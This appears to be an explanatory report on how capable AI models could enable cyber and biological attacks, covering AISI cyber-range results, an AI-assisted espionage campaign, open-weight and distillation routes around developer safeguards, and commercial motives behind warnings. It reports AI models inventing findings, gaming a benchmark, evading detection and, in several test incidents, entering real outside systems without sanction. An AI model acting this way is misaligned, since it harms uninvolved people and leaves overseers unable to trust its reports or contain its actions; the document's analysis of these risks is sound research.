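An attack on an organisation takes many steps. The attacker has to learn how the network is laid out, break into one machine, collect passwords there and use them to reach the next. A failure at any point may end the attempt. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can carry out such an attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours.

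Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. A later version of Mythos Preview that AISI received completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower includes industrial control equipment, which the earlier version had not reached because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems.

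The change from three completions to six could well be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. But a modest gain in reliability at each step can also sharply increase how often a model finishes a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at 96.3 per cent of steps would finish about 30 per cent of the time, and one that succeeded at 98.4 per cent would finish about 60 per cent of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can retry a step.

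Several features made both ranges easier to attack. AISI had built a vulnerable route into each and given the model network access at the start. Nobody was defending the networks, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker willing to spend more on tokens might do better.

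AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices, and it has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, which the institute tested with their cyber safeguards disabled. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

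| Model | Runs that completed Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

(A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.)

News reports emphasised the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared this with the five months AISI had spent building the range, which is a different task from breaking into it. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in all twelve attempts is more informative, because it means the model's true success rate on this network is very unlikely to be below about 78 per cent. AISI also saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before.

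Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits of the test that AISI acknowledged. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The Zero Energy network is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users, so it gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to search. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching. The test therefore could not show whether a model can avoid detection, keep its access once someone responds, or do real damage.

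OpenAI classifies both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by planning and executing a new kind of attack on "hardened targets" from only a general instruction, or by building working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help. AISI said its results supported the rating. Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra in September, found that the model could not defeat fully hardened targets.

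The two findings are compatible because the testers meant different things by a hardened target. AISI used a company network set up according to good practice, where one overlooked weakness may be enough to let an attacker in. Irregular's most difficult challenges involved individual products, and no model solved any of them. A hospital or local council is much closer to AISI's target, and probably less well defended, while an intelligence agency's most sensitive systems may be closer to Irregular's.

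Irregular's results on evasion also help fill the gap left by AISI. GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at finding flaws and completing multi-stage attacks, but hardly better at avoiding detection, which it managed about half the time. At that rate, an attack that had to get past three independent checks would go unnoticed about one time in seven. A network with an alert security team may therefore still be a much harder target than Zero Energy.

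### Attacks on real organisations

The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code. Anthropic said Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. It called this the first reported case of espionage run mostly by AI.

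Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports doubts from several security researchers. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security firm, said he refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Others pointed out that the attackers had relied on common hacking tools, which defenders know how to detect. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines. Security companies usually include these so that others can search their own networks and check the account.

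The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement that Claude made thousands of requests per second to say that it made thousands of requests, often several per second. The company said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It responded to the objection that it was building the tool the attackers had used by saying that defenders need the same abilities and that its own staff had used Claude heavily in the investigation. Outsiders still could not verify the 80 to 90 per cent figure. The figure also depends on how one counts, because a person who chooses the targets and builds the system around the model may contribute most of the skill while doing few of the steps.

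Anthropic also reported that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, an admission that does not suit a company exaggerating its product. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Google has since seen similar activity. Joyce described a group with suspected links to China that had used agents against Asian technology companies. The agents mapped the targets and switched between tools with little supervision. A North Korean group had sent a model thousands of prompts to analyse exploits, building a collection that would have been impractical to manage by hand. Google sells security services, so it has reasons to describe a serious threat, but it competes with Anthropic and has no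 reason to support Anthropic's account. States' use of agents in real operations is now well established, but how much of the work the agents do is still uncertain.

According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real outside systems during security tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026, mostly using basic methods. Anthropic disclosed four incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic said its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged this reckless, but found no attempt at concealment.

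On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to imitate a real attacker's conditions. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

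These incidents partly answer the objection that success on a simulated network proves little about real ones, because the models got into outside systems whose owners did not know a test was under way. But the targets may have been unusually weak, and the basic methods the models used would not work against a well-run network. Testers had also removed obstacles that an ordinary user would face. The incidents matter at least as much as evidence of a different danger, that a model could cause harm nobody asked for, since no hostile person was involved in any of them.

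### Whether the damage has grown

Showing that models help attackers cause more damage requires comparing the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred without the models. Counting attacks that involve AI is not enough, because criminals adopt new tools as other people do, and the share of attacks involving AI would rise even if the number of victims stayed the same. Britain's figures are useful for this comparison because the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has counted "nationally significant" incidents in the same way for several years and has often commented on the trend.

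| Period | Incidents or trend |
|---|---|
| Year to August 2024 | 89 nationally significant incidents |
| Year to August 2025 | 204, or about four a week |
| Spring 2026 | Still about four a week |
| September 2026 | Record numbers of patches, but no comparable rise in attacks |
| Early November 2026 | No rise in exploitation to match the flaws found |
| Late November 2026 | "A marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI |

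The two annual totals come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*, and the figure for spring 2026 comes from The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The September entry is Martin's own observation, not the agency's. So far, the number of serious incidents has not followed the models' abilities. It more than doubled before any model could complete The Last Ones, then held steady for months while the models improved quickly. The earlier jump shows that the count can change greatly for other reasons, so a future rise would not by itself prove that AI was responsible.

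Changes in the incident count also take time to detect. At four incidents a week, a 25% increase would add one a week, which is well within ordinary variation and would take about four months to distinguish from chance. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the incident figures could not yet show what effect it had.

On 24 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using agent software designed for legitimate security testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought the attackers were faster, more persistent and able to attack more targets at lower cost. It attributed this largely to how easily people could get such software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. It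 added that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no abilities beyond those already within reach.

The models seem to increase the number of attempted attacks more than the skill behind each one. Organisations can still stop most of these attacks by installing updates promptly, but many don't. Meserole expects small operators of water, energy and health services to suffer most, because skilled attackers used to consider them not worth the effort. The NCSC has not published the size of the rise or said how much damage the attacks did, so its statement supports the claim that attackers are using models more effectively, but only weakly supports the claim that the country is suffering more harm.

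The people behind the most serious incidents also had considerable skill already. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and linked about three-quarters of them to states. Such attackers may gain mostly speed from a model. They are also the least likely to be caught using one, so the record of AI-assisted attacks probably undercounts theirs.

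The NCSC expects the threat to grow. Horne warned in November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, and Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports the agency's forecast that AI-powered malware is likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028. These are predictions from an agency that wants organisations to spend more on security. In early November, however, officials acknowledged that exploitation had not yet risen in line with the discovery of flaws, even though a vaguer statement would have made the agency's warnings sound more urgent. That candour is a reason to take its later report of a rise seriously, even without the figures.

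## From a capable model to harm on a national scale: attackers, obstacles and defences

Accidents aside, a model that can plan a virus experiment or break into a network causes harm only if someone uses it for that purpose. That person must want to cause serious harm, gain access to the model despite its developer's restrictions, finish the practical work and do more damage than defenders can contain. Very few people have managed all of this, and a capable model helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

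### Who would attack

How much a model helps depends on what its user can already do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) recommends measuring this uplift separately for each kind of attacker.

| Attacker | Number and intent | What a model mainly adds | What still holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Very many people, of whom very few want mass harm | Information, and help when something goes wrong | Skill, equipment and money |
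| Trained individual | Far fewer people, some with access to dangerous material | Speed, and help outside their own field | Working alone, and colleagues who may notice |
| Organised group | Few groups want mass deaths; many want money | Knowledge that members can share out and act on | Secrecy, informers and internal quarrels |
| State | A few dozen at most with serious programmes | Speed and volume | Fear of retaliation |

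Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. States probably gain least relative to what they can already do. But a small improvement to a programme that already has specialists, private data and automated laboratories may matter more than a large improvement for somebody working in a garage.

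Few people have both the ability and the intent to kill thousands. Suppose that in a country of 300 million, one person in a million would do so if they could, and one in ten thousand has the skill (both figures are invented). If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.03. A tool that gave the skill to one person in a hundred would raise that number to three, but one that only doubled the number of skilled people would raise it to 0.06. Novices are therefore the main worry only if models help them a great deal, and in the one large laboratory trial, the models of mid-2025 did not.

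Some trained people do have bad intentions. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had sent them. He died before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had legitimate access to the material and did not need a chatbot's help. Chan and colleagues treat such insiders as a separate danger because insiders can bypass checks that would stop an outsider.

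There are far more criminal gangs than groups that want mass deaths, and gangs can do harm they don't intend. The gang behind the Colonial Pipeline shutdown said afterwards that it had wanted to make money, not cause problems for society.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a leader, Shoko Asahara, who wanted to kill large numbers of people. By the early 1990s it had some ten thousand followers in Japan, and estimates of its assets run to hundreds of millions of dollars. It began with biological weapons and tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but nobody is known to have died from these attacks. Genetic tests years later showed that its anthrax was a vaccine strain, which is harmless to people.

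The sect then turned to the nerve agent sarin. Its attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and fourteen on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, counting those who died years later, and injured thousands. Asahara had planned far larger attacks, but the factory that was supposed to produce sarin by the tonne never worked properly.

Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 CNAS study. Their account and the court record point to several obstacles, and a language model would have helped with some much more than others.

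| Obstacle | How it hindered the sect | Would a model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken knowledge | The biology team worked for years without finding out why its efforts failed | Largely, if members asked the right questions and believed the answers |
| Secrecy | Members could not consult outside experts | Partly, since a model is a private adviser, though a hosted service keeps records |
| Practical skill | Accidents and impure products | Only a little so far |
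| Production and delivery | The factory failed and the means of attack were crude | Partly on paper, much less in the building |
| Leadership | Orders from the top distorted the work and how members judged it | Probably not |

Secrecy may be the most underrated help a model could give attackers. A sect cannot ask a university why an experiment failed without risking exposure, but it could at any time ask a model running on its own computers. The answer might still be wrong, as Rodriguez and colleagues found it often was in Active Site's laboratory trial.

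A good model would probably have made Aum's biology programme difficult rather than hopeless. But Aum is only one group, and police were slow to investigate it partly because it was a registered religion. Danzig and colleagues compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in that most attempts fail but an occasional one succeeds.

### Three routes around a developer's restrictions

Developers can refuse requests and close accounts only while the model runs on machines they control. An attacker can avoid both measures by using open weights, stealing closed ones or training a new model on a closed model's answers.

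Open weights are the easiest route, because the attacker only has to wait until an open model is good enough. The length of the wait depends on what is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On another general index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

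The gap between open-weight and closed models is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the earlier GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated company network. The gap has "broadly held" since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since November, matched a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges.

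A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model that trails by four to seven months can complete tasks roughly a third to a half as long as those the leading model can.

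AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Once it closes, attackers get the ability without the safeguards, often at a lower price. A long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got much less far.

Attackers who steal a model don't have to wait. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) catalogued 38 ways to steal such files, from hacking to bribing staff, and defined five levels of security, the highest designed to withstand the most capable states. People with legitimate copies can also leak them. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of the French company's models. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep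 the theft secret and use them itself, so defenders may not learn that their time to prepare has ended.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The copier sends the stronger model many questions and uses the answers as training examples. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 making a small model called Alpaca this way, from 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) found that such imitations picked up ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. Later efforts used far more examples, including written-out reasoning, and transferred more skill. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its large R1 model, to make much smaller models good at mathematics.

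A distilled model may not inherit a dangerous specialist skill, because the stronger model may have refused the relevant questions. General programming skill is easier to copy, because no developer can have its model refuse all programming requests. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Distillation at a useful scale takes many accounts and a lot of computing power, so it is better suited to companies and states. If one of them publishes the weights, anyone can use the model.

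### Rebuilding withheld biology tools

Some developers of specialised biology software publish a description of a tool but keep the program private, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) points out that keeping the program private offers little protection if an agent can rebuild the tool from the description. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving four models the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor without internet access, and either the full paper or only its abstract. Each model had three attempts under each condition. They scored one function of each rebuilt tool against the original.

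| Tool | Original program | Average score, as a share of the original's | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed tool for designing molecules | Withheld | 99 to 102%, depending on the agent and the information | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | Public | 68 to 110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | Public | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

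These results are striking for the price of a restaurant meal, but only one of the three tools was withheld. Its score counted how many of the generated molecules were chemically valid, not how many would be useful. An agent that scored above 100 per cent had tuned its tool for the test, not built a better one. The agents may also have seen the public tools in training. An automated check found clear or possible signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, compared with 3 of 24 for the withheld tool.

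The failures are hard to interpret too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100 per cent on RFdiffusion3, but did so by returning known structures from a lookup table. The original training code also scored zero when Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran it for the same 12 hours, so the agents may have lacked computing time more than skill.

Of the help that a real copier might lack, the supplied data matters most. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that training AlphaFold 2, a program for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Gathering its training data cost about $12 billion. They also report that Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no background in biology, used a coding agent to undo a safeguard on an open biology model in a weekend. They judge the resulting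 danger low. Together the two studies suggest that controlling new, dangerous data will protect more than withholding code.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

In software, defenders have advantages over attackers. They can read their own code, test it before release and fix a flaw for every user at once. They can also get the strongest models first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* describes how Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations, including the makers of the most widely used software. There was a strong case for giving software makers access first, because the model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for its predecessor.

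Open models also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, is fairly hopeful about "Black October", when researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP and other software in quick succession. He reads the fact that responders were overstretched as a sign that the system was working. He expects the surge in discovered flaws to level off, but only after a long time.

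However, a fix protects a system only once it is installed, and publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Suppose that half of the remaining unprotected systems receive the fix every 30 days. If attackers need 60 days to work out an exploit from the fix, a quarter of the systems are still open when they finish. If a model cuts that to two days, about 95 per cent are still open. The model gives attackers almost four times as many targets without discovering any new flaws.

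Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested an even earlier stage, when a fix is visible in a program's public code but has not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Even the most careful users cannot install a fix until it is released. This was a controlled test rather than an attack, and browser makers have a fairly clear remedy, which is to release fixes sooner after they appear in the public code.

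Defending hospitals is harder. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, which Britain and the United States blamed on North Korea, disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England and caused an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Microsoft had published the fix two months earlier. Within hours, a researcher found a web address that worked as an off switch, which limited the damage. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated because hospitals cannot adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

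Old industrial controls and medical devices may also miss the early repairs. Schneier on Security argues that models are weakest on software unlike their training material, but that an attacker who is an expert in such equipment could make up for that weakness. The developer also decides which systems get help first, and the public bears the consequences if it leaves some out.

Biology may favour the attacker more, because people can't be protected with a quick update as software can. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first fully tested vaccine reached the public that December, faster than any vaccine before it. AI may shorten that time. Britain is setting up a laboratory to use AI against biological threats, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity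 Lab* (2026).

Before an outbreak begins, though, defenders against a biological attack have opportunities that a network's owner lacks, because the attacker must obtain physical materials. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies, which can check both the order and the customer. Righetti and colleagues think that mandatory screening will work better against capable agents than a model's refusals will. Chan and colleagues caution that screening has relied largely on similarity to known dangerous sequences and may miss AI-designed sequences that lack this similarity, so it must improve along with the design tools.

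### Defences outside the model

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model. They set out the idea in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) and developed it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet as a powerful technology that changes society slowly and that people can control.

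Narayanan and Kapoor's central example is a persuasive email. The model writing it has no information about whether the user is marketing a product or trying to steal passwords, because the difference lies in what the user does next. A model strict enough to prevent all phishing would have to refuse ordinary business letters. They conclude that the main defences belong where the attack happens, such as filters that scan incoming mail and browsers that warn about false websites. These also work against people who use an open model, or no model. But keeping capable models in a few hands becomes harder as costs fall, and makes everyone depend on those few.

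Much of the evidence supports them. The attackers who used Claude Code in 2025 passed their work off as security testing, and a refusal by one company's model achieves little when a similar model is free to download. Even Righetti and colleagues, who take the biological danger very seriously, want policymakers to put more weight on physical checks while keeping the safeguards on models.

The best reply is that most of this is right, but downstream defences can take too long to build. Email filters improved over decades of attacks that society could survive. Water companies cannot replace their old equipment in the few months before open models catch up, and epidemics are too dangerous for any country to learn about them by trial and error. Where a downstream defence does not exist yet, restricting the model may be the only protection immediately available, and even an imperfect restriction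 gives defenders more time.

The email example also fits a chatbot better than an agent. An agent that breaks into a company can observe whose network it is in and what it is copying, so it has more context than the wording of one message. A company that hosts a model can also look for patterns across all of an account's conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably count that monitoring as a defence outside the model. If they do, the remaining disagreement is over whether a developer should publish the weights of a model with a dangerous ability before downstream defences are ready. Their argument is a good reason to build lasting protection outside the model, but that protection may not be in place on the day of release.

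### Joining the steps in a risk model

Analysts can combine attackers, obstacles and damage in a single calculation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 paper by SaferAI and others, does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

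In an invented example, 50 gangs make four attempts a year each, succeed 5 per cent of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success. The expected loss is $20 million a year. A model then raises the number of gangs by 20 per cent, the attempts each gang makes by 25 per cent, the chance of success by 40 per cent (from 5 to 7 per cent) and the damage per success by 10 per cent. The expected loss rises to $46.2 million a year, or 2.3 times as much, although no single factor rose by more than 40 per cent.

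The SaferAI team split each attack into stages, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines, and estimated the chance of completing each stage once the previous one had succeeded. Multiplying these chances gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The team then linked its estimates to two public tests of hacking skill by asking how much an attacker would gain from a model that could solve a particular test problem. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew a value for every quantity from its estimated range and multiplied the values, which produced a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

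With the AI of autumn 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. They fell in the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies. The team attributes these falls partly to AI tools hindering the attackers and partly to flaws in its estimation method. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI.

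Those flaws are serious. Most of the numbers came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulating five imaginary experts. The team invited 43 human experts, but only nine took part, and those nine assessed only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. They estimated a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The team calls its results "illustrative" and advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

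Errors in the four quantities also multiply. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. The method still helps show where people disagree. The human experts differed far more about the number of attackers and the size of the damage than about the chances of success, yet most research on AI and hacking measures what the models can do.

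Biology offers much less history to start from, so researchers have asked forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Respondents estimated the chance that humans would, deliberately or accidentally, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

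The same people had tried to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. The virologists were the least accurate, at 40 per cent. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged.

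Parry and colleagues then asked what the forecasters would believe if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, with 25 per cent of novices succeeding with a model and 5 per cent without. The median chance of an outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. One simple explanation for the smaller rise is that only part of the risk depends on novices' skill, and the rest comes from accidents and people who are already trained. If a third of the 0.3 per cent grew fivefold and the rest stayed the same, the total would be 0.7 per cent. If that third grew tenfold, the total would be 1.2 per cent, close to the 1.3 per cent that forecasters gave when told to assume that half of the novices succeeded.

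For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, an extra 0.4 percentage points of risk would mean 400 more expected deaths in that year. But these forecasts are opinions about a hypothetical result, from people who had just overestimated a real one about fivefold. A single year without an outbreak also could not show whether 0.3 or 0.7 per cent was more accurate. Their forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models is much easier to check. They expect about 7 per cent of the novices who use those models to succeed.

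## Weighing a developer's warnings against its commercial motives

Much of the evidence about dangerous models comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic reported the espionage campaign of 2025 and the five biology cases, and OpenAI rates the danger of its own Astra models. The companies know their models better than anyone outside does, but they also gain or lose money depending on what people believe about those models. Researchers suspected a commercial motive behind the warnings about GPT-2 in 2019. The suspicion returned in April 2026, with far more money at stake, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public.

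### Who gains from alarm, and who from reassurance

A developer's warning about its product can also promote it. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", although he thought the caution was justified in this case. According to The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells*, an AFP report from the week of the announcement, people already expected Anthropic to sell shares, and awe of its technology would make the company more alluring to investors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that the company's valuation was nearing $1 trillion by the time it filed to go public.

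A warning can also create demand for a remedy the developer sells. Anthropic gave its first Mythos Preview partners a period of free use, after which it would charge them several times the price of its previous best model. In May it launched Claude Security, a tool that scans customers' code for flaws.

A developer's warnings may also gain it influence in government. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than six weeks after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The company described the model's abilities as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and offered to help officials assess such models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House to discuss Mythos while the company was still on the Defense Department's blacklist. The visit shows that a banned supplier can get a hearing if it has a dangerous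 model, but does not show that Anthropic issued the warning for that purpose.

Regulation may hurt rivals more than the company that asks for it, since a large laboratory can afford safety tests that a start-up cannot. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means shaping public rules for private advantage. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the accusation "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. However, a month earlier the company had endorsed a Californian safety law whose main duties fell on developers with revenue above $500 million rather than on start-ups.

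Developers also have commercial reasons to reassure people about the risks of their models. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials drafting the AI Act that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Being classed as high-risk would have brought heavy obligations. In 2024, OpenAI and Meta opposed a California bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm from their models. Opposing a bill is different from calling a model safe, but a company that might face such a lawsuit has a reason to do both.

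Chip makers want as many people as possible to train models. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said and accused him of believing AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. At the time, NVIDIA was fighting limits on chip exports to China that Anthropic supported. Publishers of open weights have a similar interest, because a rule against releasing dangerous models would restrict them most. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave its Llama models away, suggested that Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt".

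Critics, partners and officials have interests as well. AISLE, the company behind the best-known rebuttal of the Mythos claims, sells a competing system for finding software flaws. Wendy Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks, which sells network defences and was one of Anthropic's partners, predicted "some sort of catastrophic attack" within the year. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the administration he served opposed state regulation of AI. A reader who dismissed everyone with a motive would have almost no sources left.

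### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced the model and a programme for using it defensively. Eleven organisations joined initially, including Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

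The company said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected such abilities to spread soon to people less committed to using them safely, and warned that "the fallout—for economies, public safety, and national security—could be severe". It wanted to release equally capable models eventually, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

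In a more detailed technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

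Carlini and colleagues could give details of very few of the flaws they found, because more than 99 per cent were still unpatched. They conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published hashes, which are short codes calculated from a document. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had the same text in April. This prevents the company from inventing flaws afterwards, but it does not show that the reported flaws are serious.

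Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview contained a narrower warning than many headlines suggested. The company's safety policy had not required it to withhold the model, and it concluded overall that "catastrophic risks remain low". It also expected the risk from new biological weapons to stay low, with substantial uncertainty, even after a general release. Anthropic would probably not have included these reassurances if it had wanted only to frighten people.

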